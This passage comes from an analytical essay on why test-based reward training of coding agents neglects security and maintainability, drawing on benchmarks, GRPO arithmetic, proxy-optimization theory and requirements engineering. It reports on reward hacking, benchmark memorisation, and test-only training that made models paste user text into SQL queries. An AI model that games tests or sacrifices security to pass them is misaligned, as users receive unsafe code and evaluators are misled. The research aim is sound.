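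Training could in principle account for the consequences by having an agent make several changes to one program and rewarding it at the end. But agents already struggle to learn from long attempts. *SPROUT* (2026), a paper on training agents for long tasks, notes that one incorrect patch after hours of correct work reduces the reward to zero. Successes become rarer as tasks get longer, so the attempts that use the most compute often teach the model nothing. Adding future maintenance would make the tasks longer still and worsen this problem.

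It is also unclear how much a longer attempt would teach an agent about maintainability. *SWE-Milestone* (2026) tracked agents through successive tasks in one repository and attributed increased rework and error recovery to technical debt, meaning shortcuts that make later work harder. But Pan and colleagues traced most of the extra work later on to functional faults the agent had left in the code. Their sequences had only three changes, and in sequences that short a delayed reward would mostly penalize those faults.

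Delay can't fully explain the omission either. The harm from Patch A comes later, but a reviewer or an analyzer could spot the missing check as soon as the agent writes the patch. Delay matters more for design decisions that nobody can judge yet, such as the choice of a program structure, which may not suit a feature that a customer requests next year.

### What leaderboards report

Companies advertise coding models with benchmark scores, most of which are the percentage of tasks on which all tests pass. SWE-bench Verified was the standard benchmark after its release in August 2024. Kadam reports a 97% score, which leaves almost no room to distinguish one strong model from another.

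OpenAI had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026, when the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. One of its two reasons was faulty tasks. Its engineers audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently and found serious problems in 59.4% of them. Besides the tests that enforced specific details, 18.8% of the audited tasks had tests for functions that the description never requested.

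The other reason was contamination, meaning models had seen the benchmark's problems and solutions during training. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of original patches from memory. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the task did not clearly specify, and GPT-5.2 recalled in its reasoning the release notes that introduced the parameter.

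The later 97% score makes the problem look worse. The audit found serious faults in about 82 tasks, which OpenAI described as extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or person. A system that passes 97% of the benchmark's 500 tasks fails only 15, so it must have passed at least 67 of those 82. Better guesses about what the tests check may explain some of those passes, but memory is probably part of the explanation.

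OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, and the same thing happened. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The company then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

OpenAI objected that the tests rejected correct solutions, accepted incomplete ones or checked things that the instructions left out. None of the main faults that either audit found concerned maintainability, readability or security. Fixing them all would make the tests better at measuring functional correctness, but Patch A and Patch B would still get the same score.

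Benchmarks of this kind probably influence training, although the evidence is circumstantial. Kim and colleagues tracked their agent's progress after each round on SWE-bench Verified, and the Qwen Team judged its filter for training tasks by the scores on three versions of SWE-bench. These scores would show no improvement if a change made an agent's code much more readable but didn't raise its pass rate. Researchers who work on quality also tend to measure it narrowly. Kadam found that only 70 of 628 studies measured any quality attribute other than the one they targeted. But no study here shows that a company would have trained its model differently if leaderboards had reported other scores.

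The company behind the coding tool Cursor is a partial exception, because it added rewards for coding style when training its Composer 2 model. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) criticizes existing evaluations for mostly measuring functional correctness, when developers also care about code quality, readability, speed and cost. The company built its own benchmark from its engineers' work, and this benchmark also measures code quality. Its tasks have a median of 181 changed lines, compared with 7 to 10 in the public benchmarks. Other companies may use similar rewards without publishing them, so training may omit non-functional requirements less often than published methods suggest.

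### A worked example with eight patches

Training can still change an unrewarded quality, because the reward applies to everything in a patch that passes the tests. The calculation below illustrates this with invented results, using the GRPO method described earlier.

GRPO turns each reward into an *advantage*, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages the choices made in an attempt:

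advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely the rewards in the group are spread. Kim and colleagues use this formula with groups of eight attempts.

Suppose five of eight patches pass their tests. The average reward is 5/8, or 0.625, and the standard deviation is √(0.625 × 0.375), or about 0.484. Every passing patch gets an advantage of (1 − 0.625) / 0.484 = +0.77, and every failing patch gets (0 − 0.625) / 0.484 = −1.29. Neither number depends on how clean the code is.

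If all eight patches pass, the average reward is 1 and every advantage is zero. The agent therefore stops learning from a task once it solves the task reliably, even though its patches may still differ greatly in quality.

Now suppose that four of the eight patches are sloppy and four are clean. Three of the sloppy ones pass, but only two of the clean ones do:

| Patches | Passing | Failing | Average advantage |
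|---|---|---|---|
| 4 sloppy | 3 at +0.77 | 1 at −1.29 | +0.26 |
| 4 clean | 2 at +0.77 | 2 at −1.29 | −0.26 |

Training on this group makes sloppy code more likely, although the reward doesn't measure sloppiness. The pattern in a single group could be a coincidence, but the effect adds up if sloppy patches pass more often across thousands of tasks. If clean patches pass more often, training favors clean code instead.

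Code quality may conflict with passing tests. In the *SlopCodeBench* and SusVibes experiments, models asked for tidier or safer code did worse on functional tests. Both experiments changed the prompt, which may have distracted the models, so they don't prove that the tidier or safer of two attempts at an ordinary prompt is more likely to fail.

Adding a small reward for quality can create a new problem, because dividing by the standard deviation can make its effect large. Suppose all eight patches pass and four of them get an extra 0.01 for tidiness. The standard deviation is 0.005, so the tidier patches get an advantage of +1 and the others −1. Tidiness then gives a patch a larger advantage than passing the tests did in the first group. Cursor's team left this division out of Composer 2's training because it greatly magnifies small differences in behavior when every attempt is equally correct.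 Without the division, the tidier patches would get +0.005, compared with +0.375 for a passing patch in the first group.

### Length bias

GRPO may also contribute to verbose code. The original method, which Robeyns and Aitchison write out in full, divides each attempt's contribution by its number of tokens (words or pieces of words). A failing attempt with an advantage of −1.29 and 1,000 tokens gets a penalty of about 0.0013 per token. With 10,000 tokens, the penalty per token is a tenth of that. Training therefore discourages long failures less than short ones, and the model's failing answers tend to get longer. Among passing attempts, the same division favors short ones.

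Kadam cites a study that found this effect, most strongly for incorrect answers. Kadam also cites research on training from human preferences, in which most of the improvement in reward came from longer answers. If people or judge models generally prefer long answers, that preference might carry over to code.

The connection between this bias and verbose code is still a guess. GRPO's length bias applies to everything the model writes during an attempt, including its reasoning, and the final patch may be a small part of that. Kadam knows of no study that has measured whether verbose reasoning leads to verbose code. Developers have also started to correct the bias. Cursor's team removed the division by length and penalizes long attempts, as do Kim and colleagues with their own penalty. These corrections may be one reason newer models write less padded code, though nobody has tested this.

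### Code quality before and after training on tests

Few studies have measured the quality of one model's code before and after training with test-based rewards, which is the most direct way to find out what those rewards do to it. The clearest evidence comes from Yao and colleagues, who trained three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder model. They mainly wanted to test a reward that combined tests with program analysis, but they also trained versions with a reward based on tests alone.

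The experiments used three sets of short programming tasks. SafeSQL involves database queries and checks for SQL injection, an attack in which a user enters text that the database runs as a command. SecCodePLT+ covers 17 other kinds of security weakness. APPS+ contains algorithm puzzles and checks maintainability with MyPy, a tool that looks for missing or inconsistent type annotations (notes in the code about what kind of data a function accepts and returns). The table gives the share of programs that passed each quality check before and after training on tests alone.

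| Quality check | 0.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection (SafeSQL) | 54.1% → 4.7% | 45.9% → 8.2% | 88.2% → 5.9% |
| Other security weaknesses (SecCodePLT+) | 36.0% → 14.0% | 33.5% → 28.0% | 39.0% → 34.8% |
| Type annotations (APPS+) | 21.8% → 17.3% | 14.1% → 14.6% | 15.8% → 15.0% |

Functional correctness improved in all nine cases, for example from 64.7% to 87.1% for the largest model on SafeSQL. Security fell in all six cases where it was measured, and on SafeSQL it fell almost to zero. A drop that large at all three model sizes is unlikely to be random drift. Inserting the user's text directly into a query was probably an easier way to pass the tests than the safe method, which would make this a real example of the sloppy patches in the calculation above.

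The other results are less alarming. Maintainability, as measured by MyPy, hardly changed in the two larger models. On SecCodePLT+, the share of the largest model's programs that were both correct and secure rose from 11.0% to 28.7%, because many more of them worked.

These models are much smaller than a commercial agent, and the tasks involve single short programs. SafeSQL has only 339 training tasks, all of the same type, so an insecure pattern could spread quickly. The researchers built the security detectors themselves and designed them to catch as many problems as possible, which may produce false alarms. The experiment shows that training on tests alone can make generated code less secure, but not how often that happens when an agent trains on a broad mix of real repositories.

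Other experiments compare a model trained on tests alone with one also rewarded for quality. In Robeyns and Aitchison's study, people who did not know which model had written the code preferred the quality-rewarded version in 78.6% of 159 pairs. In *RLPF* (2026), 36.6% of the correct programs from a model trained only for correctness were no faster than a baseline, compared with 15.0% when the reward included speed. Test-based rewards evidently leave room for improvement, but these comparisons don't show whether those rewards made the code worse than it was before training.

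A flaw in a reward doesn't always show up in the trained model. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) compared training on tests that accepted some wrong programs with training on stricter tests. After 400 steps, the pass rate on new tasks was only 0.20 percentage points higher with the stricter tests, and the results ruled out a difference of more than 0.75 points. However, this experiment concerned functional correctness, which even the flawed tests mostly rewarded, whereas tests that ignore a quality attribute completely don't reward it at all.

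Training also doesn't seem to have steadily worsened the code that current models write. Across thirteen current models, Kadam found that maintainability and security improved with general capability, but efficiency did not. Companies may also have rewarded quality or trained on better examples, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of test-based rewards.

*Composer 2 Technical Report* provides the closest thing to direct evidence for a large agent. During training, Cursor's model began writing long passages of its reasoning into code comments, which makes code harder to read. The team monitored training for such habits and added further rewards to discourage them when necessary. The team published no measurements of the model's code quality before and after this stage.

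## What happens to a property the objective does not mention?

In the experiments described above, training on tests alone almost eliminated safe database queries but had little effect on type annotations. Theorists have studied when an omitted property suffers. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) proved that, under certain conditions, optimizing an incomplete objective for long enough always leads to a bad outcome. Economists who study pay had analyzed a similar problem almost thirty years earlier, and their results depend more on the details of the work.

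### An objective that covers only some of what matters

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a state of the world is a list of numbers, one for each attribute that people care about. More of any attribute is better, and each has a lower bound. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. An optimizer receives a proxy that correctly values some of the attributes and omits the rest, and it moves the world step by step toward states where the proxy is higher.

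One example is a website that recommends posts. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but optimize only the first two. The total value rises for a while, levels off and then falls. The same happens for every other pair they could have picked.

By Theorem 1, if the optimization settles on a final state, every unmentioned attribute is at its lower bound there. If maintainability, for example, were unmentioned and still above its minimum, the optimizer could lower it slightly without changing the proxy and use the freed resources to improve an attribute the proxy covers. That would raise the proxy, so the state would not be final.

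This need not be harmful, because the gains could be worth more than the losses. Theorem 2 gives a condition under which they are not. For every level of value, the set of states that resources allow and that are worth at least that much, ignoring the lower bounds, must be *compact*. Roughly, this means that moving far enough in any direction leads out of the set, because the state either requires too many resources or becomes too bad. If this condition holds and some unmentioned attribute can fall far enough, optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually pushes the total value below any chosen level. The condition tends to hold when each further unit of an attribute adds less and less value relative to the resources it requires.

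### Correctness and maintainability as two numbers

A small example shows how much the outcome depends on the starting point. Let *x* be the correctness of an agent's code and *y* its maintainability. The value of the code is x + y, but training rewards only *x*. Neither number can be negative, and the resource limit is x² + y² ≤ 100. The value is highest, at about 14.1, when *x* and *y* are both about 7.07.

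| Start | Value at the start | Most correctness with *y* unchanged | Final state |
|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 6) | 12 | (8, 6), worth 14 | (10, 0), worth 10 |
| (3, 3) | 6 | (9.5, 3), worth 12.5 | (10, 0), worth 10 |

From (6, 6), correctness can rise to 8 without lowering maintainability, because the starting state does not use all the resources. After that, each additional unit of correctness lowers maintainability by a growing amount, from about 1.3 units at (8, 6) to about 3 at (9.5, 3.1). By the end of training, the code is less valuable than it was at the start.

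Training that starts from (3, 3) ends in the same place, but the code is worth 10 instead of 6. Stopping at (9.5, 3) would have been even better, but a company with a model this weak would still be right to prefer this training to none.

### When is the harm real?

*Against Proxy Optimization*, by Neth, bases a criticism on the second starting point. Theorem 2 guarantees harm only if the lower bound of an unmentioned attribute is low enough, and in a real case it may not be. Neth's example uses the limit 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, under which lowering one attribute always leaves more room for the other, even below zero, unlike with a sum of squares. If *y* cannot fall below 0, maximizing *x* from (2, 2), worth 4, leads to about (4.25, 0), a slight improvement. The final state would be worth only 3.3 if *y* could fall to −1, and −5.7 if it could fall to −10. The theorem therefore cannot be used to predict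 harm from leaving out maintainability until someone has worked out how bad maintainability can get.

Neth also objects that compactness excludes any measure of value that has a floor. This exclusion is strange because the loss from bad software, for example, is usually limited. However tangled a program becomes, its owner can usually throw it away and pay for a new one. Security is an exception, since a breach can cost more than the program was ever worth. A floor also does not make the proxy any better. Neth compresses the value in the example into a range between 0 and 1 without changing which states are better than others. Maximizing *x* is as misguided as before, but the theorem no longer applies.

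Neth proposes two replacement conditions:

- *Minimal Balance*: in every state with the highest possible value, at least one unmentioned attribute is above its minimum. Optimizing the proxy to the end then always misses the best state.
- *Actual Balance*: some unmentioned attribute is above its minimum today, and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today's. Optimizing the proxy to the end then leaves people worse off than when they started.

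In the example of correctness and maintainability, Minimal Balance holds from both starting points. Actual Balance holds only from (6, 6), because the best state without any maintainability is worth 10, which is less than the 12 at (6, 6) but more than the 6 at the other starting point.

The difference between the best state and the final one, here about 4.1, is what Neth calls the ideal proxy loss. It is the most anyone should pay to measure and optimize everything that matters instead of the proxy. This loss is the same from both starting points, so a company whose weak model gained from training on tests could still gain more by paying for a good measure of quality.

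In Yao and colleagues' experiments, more than half of the largest model's programs were both correct and secure before training on database queries, and hardly any were afterwards. On a broader set of security tasks, far fewer of the same model's programs were both correct and secure to begin with, and the share rose with training. Models that already write good code have more to lose, and most of today's commercial agents are closer to that level than the small models in these experiments.

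All of these results concern the final state of the optimization. Neth points out that, without further assumptions about the path, we can't infer how quickly the harm comes. A training run stops after a limited number of updates and may never get close to the final state.

### Workers who are paid for some of their tasks

Economists have studied the same problem in employment. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute about paying teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics preferred a fixed wage because they expected teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests did not measure. Similarly, factory workers paid by the piece may neglect the machines they also have to look after.

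In the model, a worker divides effort between tasks, and the employer can measure only some of the results. Whether the employer should reward the measured task depends on how the tasks interact for the worker. If measurement is exact, the formula for two tasks comes down to this:

best pay rate = value of measured work − (value of unmeasured work × amount displaced)

Suppose an extra hour of measured work is worth $50 to the employer and an extra hour of unmeasured work is worth $60. If each extra hour of measured work displaces half an hour of unmeasured work, the best pay rate for measured work is 50 − 30 = $20 an hour. If measured work instead makes unmeasured work easier, so that each extra hour brings an extra half hour of unmeasured work, the best rate is 50 + 30 = $80 an hour.

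In some cases the best incentive rate for a task is zero, even when the task is easy to measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a home-remodeling contractor whose punctuality is easy to measure and whose attention to detail is not. If the job is worthless without attention to detail, and the two compete directly for the contractor's time, the homeowner should pay a fixed price with no bonus for punctuality. They reach a similar conclusion for employees who work with an asset their employer owns, when nobody can measure changes in its value. A code base is such an asset, because the agent uses and alters it and the tests do not measure its future value.

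Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2019), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, apply this lesson to AI, arguing that it can be better to reward a measurable task less strongly to protect an unmeasurable one. The advice only partly applies to coding agents. A fixed wage works in the model because the worker will do some careful work without extra pay. The closest thing an agent has is the habits it learned by imitating human code, and these do not keep pulling it back to careful work as a motive would.

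It is also not obvious how to weaken the incentive. Under the original GRPO method, rewarding a pass with 0.5 instead of 1 makes no difference, because dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards cancels the change. Weakening the incentive would require fewer or smaller updates, or a penalty for moving away from the starting model. All of these would probably reduce correctness somewhat, and there seems to be no published test of how much code quality they would preserve.

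### What do correctness and quality compete for?

In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) adapt the economists' model to AI agents, whose scarce resource is computation rather than the time of a teacher or factory worker. They prove that an agent will put less effort than is ideal into any quality the evaluation does not cover. This result is milder than Theorem 1, since the quality need not fall to its minimum and the agent may put no less effort into it than before the training.

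The proof assumes that each quality depends only on the effort devoted to it. That is doubtful for code, because the same line can make a function both correct and readable. Wang and Huang accept that an unmeasured quality can "free-ride" on a measured one in such cases, but argue that this reduces the problem and does not remove it.

Saving computation does not explain most of the faults in Patch A, because avoiding them would have taken relatively few tokens. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (Trivedi and Schmitt, 2026) cites figures showing that a task in SWE-bench Verified takes about 4 million tokens on average. Checking that a file is inside the customer's folder takes a few dozen. Restructuring a module can take far more, since it can mean reading and editing many files.

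Clean code can save computation. Trivedi and Schmitt built six pairs of repositories that behaved the same but differed in how many warnings a static analyzer gave. They had Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempt each of 33 tasks ten times in both the cleaner and the messier version. The agent passed nearly the same share of hidden tests in both, 91.3% in the cleaner versions and 92.1% in the messier ones. In the cleaner versions, it read 7.1% fewer tokens and went back 34% less often to files it had already edited.

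The token savings came mainly from tasks that involved several modules, and they varied a lot. Agents used fewer tokens on the cleaner code in 16 of the 27 tasks designed to show a difference. Both researchers work for SonarSource, which sells the analyzer used to define "clean". Still, Pan and colleagues found effects of similar size for agents that inherit their own code. When agents solved a task from both starting points, they typically used only about 3% more tokens on their own code than on the developers'.

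A reward of 1 for passing does not increase when clean code saves work later. If the training also penalizes long attempts, as some recipes do, clean code might raise the reward slightly, provided the agent writes it early enough to benefit from it in the same attempt.

Clean code could also help an agent pass the tests. *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (2026) reports that when medium-sized models refactored code, they broke it less often if it scored well on a maintainability metric designed around human readers. Claude Code showed no significant difference. This result and the unchanged pass rate in Trivedi and Schmitt's experiment suggest that test-based rewards may indirectly encourage weaker agents to write clean code, and that this effect fades as agents become able to work with messy code. Both studies looked at code that the models were given, so applying the results to code that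 a model writes itself is an extrapolation.

Some properties conflict with correctness. In *Towards Better Correctness and Efficiency in Code Generation* (2025), a sharper reward for speed made programs faster but could make them less correct, especially where the tests were limited. Quality attributes can also conflict with each other. Kadam describes a project in which repeated rounds of security improvements produced overengineered code, and training on that code made the model less useful.

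Two properties can trade off even when effort is not limited. A model writing a database query can paste the user's text into it or pass the text separately, which is safer. Both methods take about the same number of tokens, but the probabilities of the model's options must add up to 100%. If pasting passes the tests slightly more often, training makes it more common and the safer method rarer.

### Sacrifice, drift and side effects

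An unrewarded property can change for three reasons. Training may *sacrifice* it because patches without it pass more often. It may *drift* because it has no effect on the reward. Or it may improve as a *side effect* because patches with it pass more often.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, offer a way to calculate such changes. They show that a training update obeys the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next. For a property of the code itself, it is:

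change in the property's average = covariance(ω, s)

Here *s* is a patch's score on the property, and ω is the factor by which the update multiplied that patch's probability. Suppose half of a model's queries are safe (*s* = 1) and half are not (*s* = 0). An update multiplies the probability of each unsafe query by 1.1 and of each safe one by 0.9. The covariance of *s* and ω is 0.5 × 0.9 − 0.5 = −0.05, so the share of safe queries falls from 50% to 45%. The same mechanism was at work in the earlier example with eight patches.

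Soubki and colleagues trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic, with a hint such as "Another person suggested D" in each question. The reward depended only on the correct answer. When hints were right 10% or 25% of the time, the model learned to ignore them. When they were right 50% of the time, one of three runs ended with the model following almost every hint, including wrong ones. The same happened in two of three runs at both 75% and 90%. Following hints was rewarded often enough for training to reinforce it, even though a model trained without hints learned to answer 99% of the questions correctly.

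They also tracked internal features of a second model. Features that correlated with correct answers before training generally became stronger, those that correlated with wrong answers became weaker, and unrelated ones stayed about the same. Most of the change happened within three to five updates, while accuracy kept improving. At least in that short run, the unrewarded features settled instead of going to an extreme, as they do in Theorem 1.

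The equation is a form of bookkeeping and does not predict a whole training run. It also holds whatever caused the update, so a negative covariance alone does not prove that the reward was responsible. Telling the three explanations apart takes further evidence:

| Evidence | Sacrifice | Drift | Side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate of patches with the property, compared with other attempts at the same task | Lower | About the same | Higher |
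| The property over repeated training runs | Usually falls | Changes in some runs and not in others | Usually rises |
| Pass rate after training that also requires the property | Falls | Hardly changes | Hardly changes or rises |

*Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) contains a fairly clear example of drift. Some models trained on mathematics stopped putting their final answers in a box, a format the usual verifier did not require. In two runs, accuracy stayed high under the usual verifier but was 16.5% and 7.7% under a strict verifier that required the box. Training with the strict verifier prevented this without lowering accuracy, so using the box did not make correct answers less likely. The two runs also had a reward term for length, which may have contributed to the drift.

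Drift can be harmful. When a model has learned a habit almost perfectly, almost any change makes it worse, and many of a codebase's conventions are habits of this kind. But drift is easy to fix, because adding the property to the reward reduces correctness little or not at all. When a property has been sacrificed for correctness, restoring it means accepting fewer passing patches or finding a way to achieve both.

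By these standards, the loss of safe database queries in Yao and colleagues' experiment looks like sacrifice, and the small, inconsistent changes in type annotations look more like drift. The evidence on agents working in real repositories does not allow this judgment. Pan and colleagues and Patel and colleagues both found that agents succeed less often when they build on agents' code than on human code, but neither compared a model's code before and after training. *RLPF* shows that training for correctness alone leaves many programs slow, but not whether speed fell, rose or stayed the same.

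A company could run one useful test without any training. It would sample many patches for the same tasks from its starting model, score them for security or duplication, and check whether the passing patches score better or worse than the failing ones. In Soubki and colleagues' second experiment, this kind of initial correlation generally predicted which way a feature would move during training, but not how far.

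### Revising the objective

The simplest remedy in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model is to hold the unmentioned attributes constant. In the example above, training would then stop at (8, 6) or (9.5, 3), and both are improvements. For a coding agent, this could mean rewarding a passing patch only if it adds no warnings or duplicated code. But this only works for attributes that someone can measure.

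Their other remedy is to keep changing the proxy. At each stage, people work out which attributes would add the most value for the resources they use, called their *sensitivity*, and put those in the objective. In the example, an attribute's sensitivity is 1 divided by twice its current value. At (8, 6) this is 0.063 for correctness and 0.083 for maintainability, so the objective should switch to maintainability. Each stage is certain to increase the total value if it is short enough and the optimizer does not waste resources. If the optimizer may destroy an unmentioned attribute for almost no gain, the only safe choice is to switch the optimizer off immediately. If people use both remedies and the objective always contains the most and the least sensitive attributes, the process ends at the best possible state.

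Neth doubts that this method is much use, because people resort to proxies when they cannot measure everything, yet the method requires them to measure every attribute's sensitivity. Neth's more modest alternative, "chill optimization", is to use the best proxy available, stop when things seem to be getting worse, and continue only with a better proxy. This guarantees nothing about the final result, but it only requires people to notice whether the overall value is going up or down.

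Cursor's team similarly saw Composer 2 writing its reasoning into code comments and added a reward to discourage it. Long comments are easy to notice immediately. The copied page-layout code in Patch A causes no trouble until the next redesign, so the people monitoring the training would have to know beforehand to look for duplication.

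## Why do people leave quality requirements unstated, and how can they be drawn out?

A company can reward or monitor a property only after somebody has named it. Long before coding agents existed, software teams often failed to name the qualities they wanted. Researchers in requirements engineering, the study of how people find out and write down what a system needs, have documented this problem and devised methods to counter it.

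### What software teams write down

*Non-Functional Requirements in Software Architecture Practice* (Ameller, Ayala and colleagues, 2012) reports interviews with 13 software architects, the people who choose a system's design and technology, at 12 organizations in Spain. Each architect described one project. In 10 of the projects, the architect alone decided the non-functional requirements. Nine of the 13 architects wrote down no non-functional requirements, and two of the other four recorded only the initial ones.

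Eleven of the 13 architects nevertheless said that their system met all its non-functional requirements. Most gave vague answers when asked how they had checked, and one said, "We wait for the client to complain." Eight had checked something, but none had checked more than three kinds of requirement, and nobody mentioned checking security.

Most of these organizations were small or medium-sized, and few of the projects were critical. In one exception, an aerospace client had defined its non-functional requirements very well, and the architect used statistical analysis and simulation to check reliability. *How Do Software Architects Specify and Validate Quality Requirements?* also reports better documentation. It finds that teams commonly specify quality requirements but rarely validate them with automated techniques.

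The Naming the Pain in Requirements Engineering (NaPiRE) surveys cover many more organizations. The 2016 paper of the same name reports on the 2014 and 2015 round, which 228 organizations in 10 countries completed. Respondents chose their five most critical problems from a list of 21. Incomplete or hidden requirements came first, at 48%. "Unclear / unmeasurable non-functional requirements" did not make the top ten, so at most 18% chose it. Vague quality requirements may cause less trouble than other problems, but a team that never wrote down a security requirement would probably call it hidden, not unclear.

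The questions in the 2018 round were more direct. Respondents said which of eight quality attributes were particularly important to their project and which ones their requirements documents covered. *Technical Debt and Waste in Non-Functional Requirements Documentation* (Robiolo, Scott and colleagues, 2019) compares the two answers for 398 people. The percentages below are calculated from the paper's counts.

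| Quality attribute | Respondents who called it important | Share of these who did not document it |
|---|---|---|
| Usability | 255 | 38% |
| Reliability | 239 | 51% |
| Performance | 233 | 39% |
| Maintainability | 228 | 54% |
| Security | 205 | 39% |
| Compatibility | 169 | 41% |
| Safety | 107 | 64% |
| Portability | 77 | 60% |

More than half of the people who considered maintainability important therefore had no written requirement for it. Robiolo and colleagues treat this as a form of technical debt because they assume developers can't handle a requirement they don't know about. That is a little strict, since a team may have a coding standard or an automatic check that serves the same purpose as a written requirement, and the survey would still count the requirement as missing.

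### Could tests check the requirements that people do write?

In *Are "Non-functional" Requirements really Non-functional?*, Eckhardt, Vogelsang and Méndez Fernández (2016) collected every requirement that five companies had labeled as non-functional or as a quality requirement in 11 specifications. After splitting up the compound ones, they had 530 statements.

About 75% of the statements described how the system behaves. The rest described how it is built or represented, such as which platform it must run on. Statements about externally visible behavior, such as response time, made up 51.5% of the total, and Eckhardt and colleagues argue that system tests could have covered nearly all of them.

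The label "non-functional" therefore doesn't rule out training on a requirement with a test-based reward. In the invoice example, a test could request a file name that begins with `../` and check that the application refuses it. The three tests in the original pull request didn't include this check because nobody had stated the requirement, not because it was hard to test.

Maintainability is a harder case. Only 24 of the 530 statements (4.5%) concerned it, and the largest group of these described the system's internals, which a system test can't check. One specification simply required that the architecture and the programming guarantee "an easy and efficient maintainability".

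The 75% figure is probably too high for non-functional requirements in the usual sense, since 22% of the statements were functional requirements mislabeled as non-functional. The statements were also hard to classify. In a pilot, independent raters agreed so rarely that the researchers revised their scheme and then worked as a pair to classify every statement. The sample also includes only written requirements, and unwritten ones may well be harder to test.

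### Why people leave qualities out

Some qualities seem too obvious to mention. One of the architects in Ameller and colleagues' study regarded performance and security as default requirements of any project, and another could not imagine a system that wasn't secure. Robiolo and colleagues cite a study of four companies in which some teams relied on tacit knowledge, which people use without putting it into words. This can work while the same people stay on a project, but a coding agent that starts each session afresh has only the code and whatever text somebody gives it.

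Clients often notice a quality only when it is missing. One client never said that web pages had to load within two seconds, but complained when they didn't. The customers in the invoice example would likewise object to a leak they never asked the company to prevent.

Architects sometimes assumed that the technology would provide a quality. One team did not consider document security because it stored its documents in Microsoft's SharePoint. Others lacked a shared vocabulary. One architect called maintainability very important because "when something is working, we can't make changes", which is nearly the opposite of what the word means.

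Time and money also affect whether people state quality requirements. Lack of time and lack of experience were the most common causes of requirements problems in the 2014–15 NaPiRE survey, each named by 18% of organizations. An architect in the Spanish study rarely documented projects properly "because it costs money". Group discussion also seems rare, since only 9% of companies brainstormed non-functional requirements together for each individual project, according to the expert interviews in *Tailoring Stakeholder Interests to Task-Oriented Functional Requirements* (2022). Those interviews also found that companies defined security and maintainability more precisely than other qualities, which fits poorly with the NaPiRE results on maintainability.

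Finally, qualities conflict, so a team that writes them all down may find that it can't have them all. Ameller and colleagues cite a study of companies making embedded systems in which teams dropped, on average, 22.5% of their non-functional requirements as projects went on. Stating a quality also doesn't make it easy to achieve. *How architects see non-functional requirements* (Poort, Martens and colleagues, 2012), a survey of architects, found that projects tended to do worse when modifiability (ease of change) was highly critical to the business, even if the architect was aware of this. Systems that have to change a lot may just be harder to build, but awareness alone evidently didn't prevent the worse results.

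### Softgoals: the NFR Framework

The best-known method for working through such conflicts is the NFR Framework ("NFR" stands for non-functional requirement). Chung, Nixon, Yu and Mylopoulos set it out in their book *Non-Functional Requirements in Software Engineering* (2000). Its central idea is the softgoal, a goal such as "the invoices are secure" for which there is no sharp line between success and failure. A team using the framework draws a graph in roughly these steps:

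1. Name the softgoals, each with a quality and the part of the system it applies to.
2. Refine each one into narrower softgoals. The team notes whether all of them are necessary or any one is enough.
3. Under the narrowest softgoals, list the design choices that could achieve them.
4. Connect each choice to every softgoal it affects, and label the link. A choice *makes* a softgoal if it is sufficient by itself and *helps* if it contributes. It *hurts* if it works against the softgoal and *breaks* it if it rules the softgoal out.
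5. Select a set of choices and follow the links upward to see which softgoals they achieve well enough. Where positive and negative links meet, a person decides and records the reason.

The phrase "well enough" is deliberate because the framework's term *satisfice* comes from the economist Herbert Simon, who used it for settling for a good enough option instead of searching for the best one.

For the invoice download, the graph could have three softgoals at the top: security of the invoices, maintainability of the page layout and robustness against disk failures. Security needs two narrower softgoals, and both are necessary. Downloads must stay inside the customer's own folder, and error messages must not reveal how the server is organized, since that would help an attacker. For robustness, the people who run the application must find out about failures. The links from the design choices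 are then:

| Design choice | Downloads stay in the folder | Errors reveal nothing | Layout is easy to change | Operators learn of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check where the file is before opening it | Makes | | | |
| Call the shared layout function | | | Helps | |
| Paste in a copy of the layout code | | | Hurts | |
| Discard the error and return "not found" | | Helps | | Breaks |
| Show the customer the full error | | Breaks | | Helps |
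| Log the cause and show a general message | | Helps | | Helps |

The last three rows are alternative ways to handle an error. Discarding the error, as Patch A does, keeps the server's details private but doesn't tell the operators what went wrong. Showing the full error informs the operators but exposes those details. Patch B logs the cause, which serves both softgoals. It also checks the file's location and calls the shared function, so it has a positive link to all four columns and no negative ones. A developer who considered only security might have seen nothing wrong with discarding errors.

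The labels are judgments, so two engineers may disagree on whether a choice "helps" or "makes" a softgoal. The graph also doesn't specify how to measure "easy to change", which engineers have to work out separately.

### Checklists and misuse cases

A softgoal graph only helps with qualities that somebody thought of, so the framework comes with catalogs of quality types, known techniques for achieving them, and the side effects those techniques tend to have. The nine characteristics in ISO/IEC 25010 can serve as a simple catalog of quality types. A team goes through them one at a time and asks what each would mean for the feature at hand.

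For the invoice download, someone using a checklist of quality characteristics would ask under maintainability what is likely to change, and the answer is the page design. Under reliability, they would ask what happens when the disk fails. Under performance efficiency, they would ask what happens when a large customer's software requests 10,000 invoices at once, which neither patch deals with. However, a checklist also produces requirements nobody cares about. In the 2018 NaPiRE data, about 15% of respondents documented security requirements although they had not named security as important.

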